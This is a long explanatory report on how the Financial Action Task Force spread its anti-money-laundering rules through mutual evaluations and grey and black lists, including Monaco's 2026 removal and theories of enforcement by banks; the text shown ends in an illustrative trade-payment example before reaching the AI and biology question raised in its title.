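# How the Financial Action Task Force made its rules near-universal by listing countries, and whether listing could enforce AI and biology safeguards

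## How a G7 task force's rules reached more than 200 jurisdictions

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that writes rules against illicit finance and reviews how well countries apply them. The Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies founded it in 1989. Its 40 rules, the FATF Recommendations, do not bind any state in international law, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them. Jurisdictions include territories, such as the Cayman Islands, that have their own financial laws but are not states. The FATF also publishes two lists of countries that fall short, commonly called the "grey list" and the "black list". Many officials and scholars attribute the FATF's reach to countries' fear of being listed.

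Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful income. A drug trafficker might mix cash into a restaurant's takings, pass the money through companies in several countries and bring it home as a loan. Terrorist financing means raising or moving money for terrorist groups or attacks. Some of that money comes from lawful sources, such as wages or charitable gifts, so investigators have to ask where it is going as well as where it came from.

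Under the Recommendations, governments should make both activities crimes, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, find out who really owns companies, and help foreign investigators. Many of the duties also apply to businesses outside finance, such as casinos and estate agents. The wording is broad, and each government writes its own laws to meet the Recommendations.

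### A body without a treaty

The FATF was created by a decision at a summit rather than by treaty, and its members have renewed or rewritten its mandate by agreement among themselves ever since. Lawyers class the Recommendations as soft law, meaning standards that states accept politically and can ignore without breaching a legal duty. Pavlidis (2021), in *Financial Action Task Force and the Fight against Money Laundering*, argues that this label understates their force, because members comply consistently enough for the rules to work as obligations in practice. This is partly because parliaments write the Recommendations into statute, after which they bind banks like any other law. The European Union, for example, has legislated along FATF lines in a series of directives since 1991.

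The FATF cannot fine a country or give orders to a bank. The Congressional Research Service (2005), which advises the US Congress, described the FATF as having no enforcement capability, though it can suspend a member that fails to comply in time. Its offices are in the Paris headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly rich countries, but it is not part of the OECD. A small secretariat prepares the work but has no vote.

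The members make decisions at the Plenary, a meeting held three times a year. There they adopt the Recommendations, approve the budget, appoint the president and decide who may join. They act by consensus. *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, published by the corruption research centre U4, points out that this gives every member a veto in practice. The more than 160 jurisdictions outside the membership have no veto, and their exclusion from rule-making is a continuing source of complaint.

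### Peer pressure, 1989 to 2000

By the late 1980s the G7 governments regarded the drug trade as an emergency and saw its profits as a way to attack it. At their Paris summit in July 1989, the G7 leaders and the president of the European Commission set up the Financial Action Task Force, with a one-year mandate to study money laundering and recommend countermeasures. France held the first presidency. Working groups covered the methods and scale of laundering, legal questions, and administrative and financial cooperation. In April 1990 the task force published its findings and its original 40 Recommendations.

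Later accounts disagree about the number of founders, some giving sixteen and others eleven. Two records from 1990 support sixteen and give no basis for eleven. According to the FATF (1990), eight countries were invited in addition to the G7, for their expertise and to bring in other views. John Major, then Britain's finance minister, named them in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1990): Austria, Australia, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. These fifteen countries and the European Commission make up the sixteen initial members that Pavlidis counts. The OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, also contributed to the first report, but as outside organisations.

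Members extended the temporary body's life after its first year, and in 1994 they decided to keep it for another five years, according to the FATF's 1993–1994 annual report. In 1996 they widened the Recommendations from drug money to the proceeds of other serious crimes.

For most of the 1990s the FATF had no settled procedure for punishing countries that didn't comply. Early on, delegates considered public lists of good and bad performers but chose to rely on peer pressure instead. At first each government completed a yes-or-no questionnaire on whether it had implemented each Recommendation. The answers lacked the detail to be useful, so the members added mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries visit, interview officials and write a report for the Plenary to discuss.

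Two members still fell short of the rules under this approach. Turkey had not made money laundering a crime, and Austrian banks still offered anonymous accounts. The other members responded with a series of increasingly severe measures, starting with extra reporting to the Plenary, then letters from the president and a visit by a delegation. The most severe was expulsion, together with a call for banks everywhere to take special care with the country's business. Both governments resumed cooperation and kept their membership, and the other members eased the pressure before either had complied in full.

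### The first blacklist, 2000 to 2006

The FATF was less patient with non-members. Its members worried that financial centres with weak rules or strict secrecy would attract the money that members' own banks now had to question, and Seychelles had openly tried to profit from such business. In February 2000 the FATF set out 25 criteria and a procedure for identifying what it called "non-cooperative countries and territories". Four regional review groups of officials from member governments collected each country's laws, compared them with the criteria and drafted a report. The country could comment in writing and argue its case in person before the Plenary adopted the report. The FATF published the first list in June 2000.

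FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative* reports that review groups examined 47 countries or territories in two rounds, and that the Plenary listed 23 of them, 15 in 2000 and 8 in 2001. FATF opened no new reviews after 2001. Countries came off the list one by one as they changed their laws, and the last, Myanmar, was removed in October 2006.

Every listed country thus left the list, but the blacklist had met resistance from the countries it targeted and from some of the FATF's own members. The most consequential resistance came from the IMF, which lends to governments in financial difficulty, and the World Bank, which finances development. Both were preparing to assess countries against the Recommendations, and the blacklist violated the principles on which their assessments rested. The IMF's decisions repeatedly said that the process had to be "uniform,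 voluntary, and cooperative". For the blacklist, FATF members picked which countries to review, used criteria separate from the Recommendations as a whole, and did not need the country's agreement.

In July 2002 the IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member governments, conditionally adopted the Recommendations as a standard for the IMF's own work (IMF 2002). Three of the four conditions concerned a common method of assessment and its use. The fourth was that the FATF not start another round of blacklisting, at least during a 12-month trial of the new assessments. Several directors thought this too weak and wanted the FATF also to rule out further rounds after the trial and promise never again to assess a country without its consent. The FATF's incoming president had already told the Board in June that the FATF had no plans "at present" for another round.

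That careful wording left open a return to blacklisting. When the Board reviewed the trial in March 2004, some directors warned that the IMF would have to reconsider working with the FATF if blacklisting resumed, according to the IMF (2004). It never resumed in that form. The IMF's condition does not fully explain why, since the FATF had stopped opening reviews a year before the Board imposed it. But the condition did make it harder to start another round, because the FATF would have lost its most useful partners.

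### The present lists and the open-ended mandate

The FATF soon returned to listing. In 2007 it began a new procedure, under a committee called the International Co-operation Review Group, that dealt with members and non-members together. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, called for a stronger version that would name deficient countries publicly and regularly. The present lists date from 2010. Listing normally starts from a mutual evaluation, the same kind of examination other countries go through, which answers part of the IMF's old complaint about uniformity.

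The grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", contains countries that have agreed to complete reforms by set deadlines. The black list, officially "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action", is for the most serious cases. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), based on a US Treasury notice, reports that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the grey list on 30 October 2026. It also reports that Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the black list. The FATF asked governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to require closer checks on business with Myanmar.

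Meanwhile, the FATF had become permanent, which its founders had not planned. The editorial *When the FATF comes calling* (2024) traces this to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the FATF took on terrorist financing. That explanation is politically persuasive, because no government was likely to close the body afterwards. Formally, though, the mandate still had an end date until April 2019, when members made it open-ended. They could have based the FATF on a treaty at that point but, as Pavlidis notes, chose not to, regarding the existing model as a success. They made only modest changes, agreeing that ministers would meet every two years and extending the president's term from one year to two.

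### Regional bodies, the Security Council and the lenders

The FATF's rules began as club standards, meaning rules that a small group of powerful states writes and then presses on others. To make them universal, the FATF needed ways to obtain commitments from countries it did not intend to admit. Ministers made this an explicit aim in the mandate they adopted in May 2004. Its objectives included more members, closer relations with regional bodies and non-members, and stronger cooperation with the IMF and the World Bank (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

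Regional bodies did the most to widen formal participation. There are nine of these organisations, modelled on the FATF:

- the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering
- the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force
- the Eurasian Group
- the Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group
- GABAC, for Central Africa
- GAFILAT, for Latin America
- GIABA, for West Africa
- MENAFATF, for the Middle East and North Africa
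- MONEYVAL, for European countries, mostly outside the FATF

A government that joins a regional body endorses the Recommendations and agrees to be evaluated by its neighbours, using the same method that the FATF applies to its own members. It also gets help from the body. The Asia/Pacific Group, for example, helps members draft laws and train investigators, prosecutors and judges. The regional bodies are legally independent, with no hierarchy between them and the FATF, but under principles agreed in 2012 only the FATF writes the standards. The regional bodies may attend the Plenary, sit in its working groups and comment on drafts.

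By 2002 the FATF, the regional bodies and an association of offshore bank supervisors together already represented almost 130 jurisdictions, according to the OECD (2002). The first blacklist exercise had examined only 47, so most of these jurisdictions had never faced a blacklist review, and listing cannot have directly caused them to take part. Some may still have joined to avoid a review. Joining a regional body is voluntary in law, but failure to take part is now one of the grounds on which the FATF can open the review that leads to listing, according to U4. This makes the effects of membership and listing hard to separate today.

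In Resolution 1617 of July 2005, the United Nations Security Council strongly urged all UN members to implement the Recommendations. The UN Charter obliges states to carry out the Council's decisions, but urging creates no comparable duty. Later UN texts, which Pavlidis quotes, stress the FATF's "essential role" in setting global standards and encourage states to cooperate with it. Because the Council has worldwide authority, its support made it harder for governments to dismiss the Recommendations as the private preferences of rich countries.

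The Council also influences the FATF. Several Recommendations ask countries to apply the Council's financial sanctions, which already bind every UN member, so the experts who carry out a mutual evaluation are partly checking existing duties. When the Council changes those duties, the FATF updates its Recommendations to match. In June 2026, the Plenary amended Recommendation 6, on sanctions against terrorists, to include the Council's exemption for humanitarian aid (FATF, 2026).

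The IMF and the World Bank brought staff, money and a membership that covered most of the world. After the conditional decision of July 2002, the FATF endorsed the common assessment method in October and the IMF's Board did so in November, according to the IMF. The FATF also agreed to make experts available for missions led by the two lenders, according to the OECD. The 12-month trial covered 41 jurisdictions. The IMF assessed 20 of them, the World Bank six and the two together seven, so the lenders carried out about four-fifths of the assessments. The FATF and the regional bodies did the other eight. In March 2004 the IMF made such assessments a regular part of its examinations of countries' financial systems.

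Countries were given technical assistance as well as assessments. Over two years the IMF counted 85 assistance projects for individual countries, benefiting 63 of them, and 32 regional projects that reached more than 130. This made the rules easier for poor countries to accept, since outsiders would help draft the laws and train the people who had to apply them. The trial also showed that, despite such help, many lower-income countries had the essential laws but lacked the resources and training to carry them out. Compliance was weaker with the newer rules on terrorist financing than with the original 40, often because countries had not yet passed the necessary laws.

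The FATF's own membership grew much more slowly than the network. It started with sixteen members and by the mid-2000s had 31 countries and territories and two international organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia joined in 2003, China in 2007 and India in 2010, which weakened the charge that the FATF spoke only for the West. Older descriptions give 39 members, but the Austrian Finance Ministry's *Financial Action Task Force* puts the current figure at 40. Indonesia was the latest to join, in 2023. Two of the 40 are regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Russia was still suspended in June 2026.

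The FATF says the wider network around these 40 members includes more than 200 jurisdictions. It has recently tried to involve non-members more closely. Jamaica and Nigeria now attend the Plenary as individual countries, as guests from their regional bodies, and in June 2026 the chairs of the regional bodies began meeting with the FATF president in a new Global Strategy Group. The group coordinates and advises, but only the members can adopt or change a Recommendation.

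## How a country is evaluated, listed and removed

A listing normally begins with a mutual evaluation. The process takes about two and a half years at the quickest, from choosing the assessors to placing the country on the grey list, and the country gets several chances to avoid being listed. FATF (2024) sets out the steps in a rulebook that its members adopted in March 2022 and amended in October 2024.

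### Two sets of ratings

The assessors give each country 51 ratings. Forty of these, one for each FATF Recommendation, are for technical compliance, meaning whether the country's laws and institutions match the Recommendation's text. These forty ratings use a scale of compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. The assessors count only laws in force by the end of their visit, not bills still before parliament.

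The other 11 ratings are for effectiveness, or whether the laws produce results. Each covers an "immediate outcome" defined by the FATF, such as whether the authorities understand the country's risks, convict money launderers or confiscate criminals' assets. Assessors rate each outcome high, substantial, moderate or low, based on statistics, case files and interviews, and the country must prove that its system works. A government that has copied the Recommendations into law but never prosecutes anyone can therefore score well on the 40 Recommendations and badly on the 11 outcomes.

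### From the choice of assessors to the Plenary

Planning for an evaluation starts at least 18 months before the Plenary that will discuss the report. At least seven months before the visit to the country, the FATF president confirms a team of five or six assessors, mostly officials from member governments. The team must include at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement expert. All assessors must complete a training course and disclose conflicts of interest. Every FATF member must do a share of this work, and any member that has supplied too few people by the end of the current round in June 2031 will have to pay a charge.

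Also seven months ahead, the country reports which of its relevant laws have changed since its last evaluation. Other governments describe how well it cooperates with their investigators, and the country may respond. The assessors then write a short note on which areas they will examine most closely and which they can examine less closely.

Assessors do most of the legal analysis before they visit the country, which leaves the visit mainly for questions about effectiveness. The country sees a first draft of this analysis five months before the visit and a second, with provisional ratings, three months before. Between the two drafts, it submits its evidence on the 11 outcomes.

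The visit lasts 13 to 16 working days, of which nine or ten go to meetings with government agencies, banks and other businesses. Assessors can ask to meet private firms without an official in the room, since an official might discourage frank answers. They spend the last two or three days drafting and agreeing on provisional ratings, and leave the government a written summary of their main findings.

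At least 29 weeks then pass before the Plenary. The assessors take about five weeks to write a full draft, the country has four weeks to comment, and the assessors have four more to revise it. Outside reviewers, usually three, get three weeks to check the new draft for mistakes and for consistency with reports on other countries. They can criticise the report but cannot change it. The assessors and the country meet in person at least nine weeks before the Plenary to settle what they can, and all delegations receive the text three weeks later.

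The Plenary spends three or four hours on each report, working through a list of disputed issues, usually five. Delegations can change the text only by consensus. This makes it hard for a country and a few allies to get a rating raised, but it can also leave a mistaken rating in place if a few delegations defend it. After adoption, governments and assessment bodies have two weeks to report serious quality problems. Unless two of them raise the same problem, the FATF publishes the report, usually within six weeks of the Plenary.

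The FATF follows these steps for its own members. The regional bodies' procedures are supposed to be equivalent, and the IMF or the World Bank occasionally leads an evaluation in place of the FATF.

### The new round

The FATF began its current round of evaluations in 2024. Belgium and Malaysia were the first countries it assessed, according to FATF (2025), and the Plenary adopted their reports in October 2025. Both came out that December. FATF (2026) reports that Austria, Italy and Singapore followed in February 2026, and Canada and Türkiye in June.

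Evaluations now take place every six years. They used to take place about once a decade, according to AML Intelligence, a trade publication. The longer gap made the ratings a poor guide to a country's current condition, because a government could rewrite most of its financial law, or stop enforcing it, between reports. The new method also gives more weight to effectiveness, and assessors now judge banks and other financial firms separately from businesses such as casinos and estate agents, so that good work by the first group can no longer hide poor work by the second.

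Each report now comes with a roadmap of "key recommended actions", normally no more than two or three for each outcome on which the country did poorly. According to FATF (2022), countries have three years to complete these actions and automatically face a series of measures if they fail. For members, the first measure is a mission to meet ministers within six months. A formal public statement comes next, and the Plenary may then consider suspending the country's membership.

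The older rules still apply to countries evaluated in the previous round. These countries are listed and removed in broadly the same way, but they don't have the new three-year roadmap.

### The scores that lead to review

After adopting a report, the Plenary assigns the country to one of three kinds of monitoring. Under regular follow-up, the default, the country reports on its own progress after three years. Under enhanced follow-up, outside experts check that progress. One non-compliant rating, or one low rating for effectiveness, is enough to put a country under enhanced follow-up.

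The worst performers go to the International Co-operation Review Group, the committee that prepares the lists. FATF refers a country to it if the country meets any one of these tests:

- 15 or more of the 40 technical ratings are partially compliant or non-compliant
- three or more of six core Recommendations have one of those two ratings
- nine or more of the 11 effectiveness ratings are moderate or low, with at least two of them low
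- six or more of the 11 effectiveness ratings are low

The six core Recommendations cover the crimes of money laundering (Recommendation 3) and terrorist financing (5), sanctions against terrorists (6), customer checks (10), record-keeping (11) and reports of suspicious transactions (20). A country cannot protect itself by passing good laws alone, because two of the four tests concern only effectiveness.

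A country can also come under review for reasons other than its scores. Any delegation, from the FATF or a regional body, can nominate a country if it knows from direct experience that the country poses a serious risk, is dismantling its laws or consistently refuses to help foreign investigators. If the Plenary accepts the nomination, the country enters review without the usual grace period. A country is also subject to review if it belongs to neither the FATF nor a regional body, or if it blocks publication of its evaluation.

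### Which countries the FATF reviews first

Failing one of these tests doesn't by itself lead to a listing, because the Review Group gives priority to countries whose weaknesses could affect the international financial system. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria, and it now gives priority to any country that is an FATF member, is classed as high-income by the World Bank, or has more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits), used here as a measure of the financial sector's size. The previous threshold was $5 billion in financial-sector assets.

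The high-income condition covers small, rich financial centres that might otherwise fall below the $10 billion threshold, except those with two banks or fewer. FATF members get no exemption, however small their financial sectors are.

The poorest countries have some extra protection. If a country is above $10 billion but is on the United Nations list of least developed countries, the Review Group can exempt it from review by agreeing by consensus that it poses no significant risk. One objecting delegation can therefore keep the country in line for review. If the review goes ahead, the country normally gets two years to improve instead of one. People disagree about whether these changes answer the complaint that listing is unfair to poor countries.

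Countries that fail the tests but don't meet the conditions go into a pool. Their regional body, or the FATF for its members, follows their progress, and the Review Group checks each year whether they have crossed the threshold. The Review Group can also start a full review of a country in the pool at any time. A small, poor country can have very bad ratings for years without appearing on either list, so the lists are not a ranking of the world's worst performers.

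### From observation to removal

A country chosen for review first enters an observation period, usually 12 months, in which it works on its roadmap without being listed. For FATF members, this period starts when the Plenary adopts the evaluation. For other countries, it starts when the FATF approves the roadmap, usually one Plenary later.

At the end of the period, a regional sub-group of the Review Group, called a Joint Group, examines what the country has done. It rates each action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. If every action is at least largely addressed, the country leaves the process without being listed.

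Otherwise the Joint Group consults the country and draws up an action plan, which is a revised roadmap with a deadline for each item. The FATF asks the government for a "high-level political commitment" to carry it out. Once the country has agreed and the Plenary has adopted the plan, the FATF publicly names the country as under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. Being on the grey list is therefore a sign of cooperation as well as failure. A government that refuses to commit risks the harsher public statements that the FATF uses for the black list.

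The voting rules affect how easily a country can escape review or listing. When a Joint Group agrees on a proposal, only a consensus in the Plenary can change it. If delegations remain divided at every level, nothing changes, so a country already under review stays under review. But a new public statement needs consensus in the Plenary, so in principle one determined member could block it.

A listed country reports on its progress at every second Plenary if none of its early deadlines has passed, and at every Plenary if it has missed most of its deadlines. About a year after the country's political commitment, the Review Group begins to consider whether overall progress is sufficient. The group can find progress insufficient if most of the actions are overdue or the government has stopped cooperating. The FATF can then call on other countries to apply extra checks and, if that fails, countermeasures.

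When the Review Group finds that a country has completed its plan, it recommends a final visit. A team of at least five people, normally staying two days, meets a minister, the responsible agencies and private firms, and looks for evidence that the reforms are working and will last. The Review Group considers the team's report at its next meeting, and if it is satisfied, the country comes off the list. FATF removed Algeria and Namibia in this way in June 2026.

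Before a country is removed from the grey list, the visitors check its action plan but do not evaluate the country again. The plan covers only the most important weaknesses, and other problems are left until the next evaluation. The country has to apply separately to have its technical ratings raised, so it can leave the list with many of its poor ratings still on record.

### What the lists ask of other countries

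The October 2026 Plenary added no countries to either list. It removed four from the grey list, cutting it from 22 jurisdictions to 18, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). The table combines those removals with the names in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), from June.

| List | Jurisdictions after 30 October 2026 | What the FATF asks of other countries |
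|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the findings into account when assessing risk; no extra checks required |
| Black list | Myanmar | Enhanced checks |
| Black list | Iran, North Korea | Countermeasures |

The FATF asks banks only to weigh its findings on a grey-listed country alongside other information about risk. It warns against de-risking, which means dropping a whole class of customers or countries instead of assessing each one, and asks governments to keep humanitarian aid, charities' funds and migrants' remittances flowing. Finanssivalvonta's *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial supervisor, repeats these cautions after each Plenary. Banks often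 react more strongly than the FATF asks, which is central to the argument that markets enforce its rules.

For Myanmar, the FATF asks for enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk. In practice, a bank asks more about who its customer is, where the money came from and what a payment is for. Here too, aid and remittances are supposed to continue. 品傳媒 reports that the FATF will consider countermeasures if Myanmar makes no progress by February 2027. The FATF has also given Vietnam, whose action plan is overdue, until the February Plenary to make tangible improvements.

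Countermeasures restrict business with a country. The FATF asks governments to make their banks close the correspondent accounts that let North Korean banks make payments abroad. It also asks governments to close any branches or subsidiaries of North Korean banks on their territory and to limit dealings with North Koreans. The examples Finanssivalvonta gives for Iran are milder, such as restrictions on opening branches and representative offices of Iranian financial institutions. The FATF will consider suspending these measures if Iran ratifies and carries out the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing in line with FATF standards.

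Under Recommendation 19, countries should act on these requests, and assessors rate every country's compliance. A government that ignores a request to act against Iran could therefore lower its own rating.

### Monaco, June 2024 to October 2026

Monaco's economy depends heavily on banking, finance and property. MONEYVAL, the regional body for much of Europe, evaluated the country in 2023. The FATF put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024, after its government made the required political commitment.

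NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) reports that the main complaint was about results. Under the action plan, Monaco was to understand better how the proceeds of foreign tax fraud reached it, seek the seizure of criminals' assets abroad more often, and seize more suspect property in general. It was also to impose tougher penalties for breaking the rules, including those on who really owns a company, speed up court cases, and give more resources to the unit that analyses suspicious transactions.

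Monaco hired more prosecutors and passed further reforms. Its financial security authority grew from about 20 staff to nearly 80 over four years, and in 2026 the authority fined the Swiss bank UBS €6 million for compliance failings. The listing can't explain all of the hiring, because those four years began well before Monaco was listed in June 2024. Some of it may have been a response to the evaluation or an attempt to avoid the list.

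The Plenary approved progress reports from Monaco in October 2025 and February 2026, according to NEWS.MC. In June 2026, it made an initial finding that Monaco had substantially completed its plan. The local report *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) called this a preliminary pass because the visit was still to come.

On 30 October 2026, the FATF removed Monaco from the list. It cited better cooperation in tracing criminal assets, tougher penalties, more resources and more seizures, according to *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (Brodie, 2026). These improvements closely follow the action plan. Monaco must keep working with MONEYVAL, which will evaluate it again.

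Monaco had spent 28 months on the grey list. Among the countries removed the same day, Côte d'Ivoire had been listed for two years, Bulgaria for three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four, based on the listing dates in 品傳媒.

Leaving the grey list did not end the legal consequences for Monaco. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which normally follows the FATF's, and had added Monaco with effect from August 2025. EU law requires banks to apply enhanced checks to business with countries on that list, even though the FATF does not ask for such checks on grey-listed countries. Monaco was still on the EU list when the FATF removed it from the grey list. Removal from the EU list requires a separate decision by the European Commission and then a period of scrutiny, so NEWS.MC expected that the checks could continue for several months.

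## The case that banks and investors enforce the standard

Many scholars and officials believe that the market imposes the penalty that the FATF cannot. In their view, banks and investors treat the lists as a warning and charge listed countries more or stop dealing with them, which gives governments a reason to change their laws. *How strongmen abuse tools for fighting financial crime*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes the popular version of this argument from an *Economist* article, which says that grey-listing "causes capital inflows to dwindle as foreign banks retreat".

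Two political scientists have done the most to develop the argument. Daniel Drezner of Tufts University explains why a few rich governments can set a rule for everyone else, and Julia Morse of the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains how the pressure reaches a particular country.

### Drezner on large markets and small clubs

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Drezner measures a government's regulatory power by the size of its domestic market. Foreign firms depend on a large market more than it depends on any one of them, so its government can set the terms of entry. He counted only two great powers, the United States and the European Union. According to a review published by the Carnegie Council, each had an economy of more than $10 trillion, and together they took 41 percent of world imports. China would have to be counted as a great power today.

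Drezner calls enough common ground among the great powers "a necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance". Other countries adopt the rules those powers agree on, sometimes unwillingly, but disagreement among the powers produces rival rules. On genetically modified crops, for example, Washington and Brussels wrote different standards, and other countries split between them. *Globalization, harmonization, and competition* (Drezner, 2005) compares that outcome with the one on money laundering.

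The theory also explains why the great powers use clubs. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner describes how the United States and the EU wanted stricter financial rules after the crises of the 1990s. Banks in developing countries faced high costs in meeting those rules, and their governments could have obstructed the rules in an organisation open to all. Rich countries have more votes at the IMF and the World Bank, but the habit of deciding by consensus was an obstacle even there. The great powers therefore wrote the rules in smaller bodies. Drezner's example is the Financial Stability Forum, a group of finance officials mainly from rich countries, but the FATF's small membership gave it the same advantage. Banks in rich countries did not much like the new rules either, so he does not think their lobbying explains the outcome.

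Drezner's account explains who wrote the rules better than it explains when other countries began to follow them. The United States and the EU both wanted action on terrorist financing from 2001, yet by Morse's count only about 20 countries had strong laws against it in 2009. Most of the others acted after the current lists began in 2010. Morse offers a theory of why those lists made a difference.

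### Morse on lists as information

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that a public rating can change a government's policy when banks and investors regard the body that issues it as a credible judge and the rated countries compete for money from abroad. Banks and investors may then "restrict access to capital in noncompliant states", which encourages those states to comply.

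The FATF's listings are credible partly because most rest on outside evaluations and published thresholds, and partly because the FATF lists its members' allies. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden 2022), a review of Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, reports Morse's finding that at least 18 official US allies had appeared on the grey list. Morse contrasts the FATF with the European Commission, which tried and failed to publish a comparable list in 2019. That is a single case, and diplomatic protests can block a list however expert its compilers are.

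A credible list can still be a poor measure of risk. Morse concedes that policymakers do not agree on what a high-risk country looks like. The United States, for example, has strong laws, but its financial system is so large that even a small share of criminal money would be an enormous sum. Morse's argument requires only that banks and their regulators accept the list as a reasonable guide, because a bank that has to justify its choices to an inspector needs a standard the inspector will recognise.

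The condition about competition limits where the theory applies. The Philippines has a lot to lose because it depends on foreign banks to transfer the wages that its migrant workers send home. North Korea does so little business with foreign banks that they have almost nothing left to withdraw.

Morse calls the process "unofficial market enforcement" because the FATF does not order it. This makes it hard for a listed government to resist because, as Zerden explains, the government cannot persuade the FATF to tell the banks to stop when the banks made the decision themselves. The United States also benefits, since it can put pressure on a country without facing the full political consequences of imposing sanctions or publishing its own list.

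### How a list reaches a bank's compliance department

Banks have little commercial reason to investigate customers who pay their fees, so governments began to require it by law, starting in the United States with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Most countries' rules now call for closer checks on risky customers, but banks often have to work out for themselves which customers are risky. The FATF lists help them do this, though national rules vary in how strongly they direct banks to use the lists.

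Bermuda's rules are among the stronger ones. Its 2008 regulations, quoted by the Government of Bermuda (2026), require enhanced checks, scaled to the risk, on customers and transactions from any country that the FATF or its Caribbean regional body has identified as higher-risk. The EU's list also makes such checks compulsory, as in Monaco's case. New Zealand's regulator only tells firms to stay up to date with the FATF grey list.

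The United States uses softer wording for the grey list. Newsroom America reports that after the October 2026 Plenary, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau responsible for money-laundering rules, told banks that they "should consider" the FATF's stance when reviewing their policies. FinCEN had explained what this involves in a longer notice earlier in the year, *Financial Action Task Force Identifies Jurisdictions* (2026). There it reminded banks that an existing regulation, 31 C.F.R. § 1010.610(a), requires them to monitor the accounts they hold for foreign banks and apply enhanced measures "where necessary". A grey-listing therefore adds no new duty, but it gives a bank one more fact to explain if something goes wrong.

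The black list has firmer consequences. FinCEN advises enhanced checks on accounts for banks licensed in a country that an intergovernmental body has designated as non-cooperative, but only if the United States belongs to that body and its representative agreed with the designation. This advice covers Myanmar. American banks may not hold accounts for Iranian or North Korean banks at all, but those bans come from US sanctions and regulations, some of which go further than the FATF asks, so they, and not only the FATF's listing, may explain why money leaves Iran.

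Fines make banks more cautious than the wording of these rules requires. The US government fined HSBC $1.9 billion in 2012, and Standard Chartered later paid $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. Morse puts worldwide fines for anti-money-laundering failures in 2021 at close to $2 billion. FinCEN tells banks not to use their duties as a reason for "wholesale or indiscriminate de-risking", but it mentions no penalty for doing so in its notice. A bank loses some fees if it drops a harmless customer, but may face a fine and months of bad publicity if it keeps a criminal one.

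Banks enter the list into compliance software, which scores each customer on details such as the type of business and the countries involved. A high score sends the customer's payments for closer inspection. Morse thinks the FATF list is influential partly because it is easy to enter into such models. *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide for compliance staff from a training firm called the Institute for Financial Integrity, recommends including the listings but warns that listed countries do not all carry equal risk. It advises reading the mutual evaluations too. That takes much longer than changing a score, and a bank may have little reason to do it for a country that brings in little business.

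Rating agencies pass the warning on to investors. When Panama returned to the list, Moody's warned that some international institutions might cut back their dealings with Panamanian banks.

### Correspondent accounts and access to dollars

Most banks have no branches abroad, so they make foreign payments through accounts at banks in other countries, known as correspondent banks. A Kenyan bank might keep dollars at a bank in New York and euros at one in Frankfurt. When a Kenyan importer pays a Vietnamese supplier in dollars, the money usually moves between accounts at American banks. Those banks must follow US law, which requires them to monitor the foreign banks they serve.

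This gives the United States, and to a lesser degree the euro countries, influence over trade that doesn't involve their own companies. A bank can replace one New York correspondent with another, but the new one has the same regulators. The bank could switch to another currency only if its customers' trading partners would accept it.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that earlier research missed this kind of power because it looked at market size or at trade between pairs of countries, rather than at who controls the central points of a network. This changes Drezner's argument, because the United States can put pressure on a country that sells it almost nothing, as long as that country uses dollars. The US rule on Iran extends that pressure to banks in third countries by preventing them from using their accounts at American banks to process transactions involving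 Iranian banks. *America's Underground Grand Strategy*, Drezner's later commentary on Farrell and Newman's work, notes that Washington developed many of these tools after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and now uses them against other great powers.

Controlling the network does not mean controlling every bank's decisions. *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade* (Morse 2019) cites a 2015 World Bank survey in which 75 percent of large global banks said they had withdrawn from correspondent relationships. The survey covered the whole market, and the FATF was only one cause of the withdrawals. Another was Basel III, international standards that required banks to hold more capital and easily sold assets after the 2008 financial crisis. Serving small foreign banks had also never been very profitable.

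### One payment before and after listing

Suppose a furniture maker in a small developing country sells $50,000 worth of chairs to a chain of shops in Chicago. The example is invented, but it follows the normal steps of trade finance.

Before the listing, the buyer's bank in Chicago issues a letter of credit, which is a promise to pay once the furniture maker presents documents showing that it has shipped the chairs. The furniture maker's local bank confirms the letter, promising to pay if the Chicago bank defaults. The local bank also lends the firm money for wood and wages, because the promised payment makes the loan fairly safe. The firm needs the loan to cover the gap between production and payment. The median gap in international trade is about two months, according to research that Morse cites.

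After the chairs are shipped, the Chicago bank sends $50,000 to the local bank's account at its correspondent in New York. The correspondent's software checks the names on the payment against sanctions lists, finds no match and credits the account the same day. The local bank then pays the furniture maker and collects repayment of its loan.

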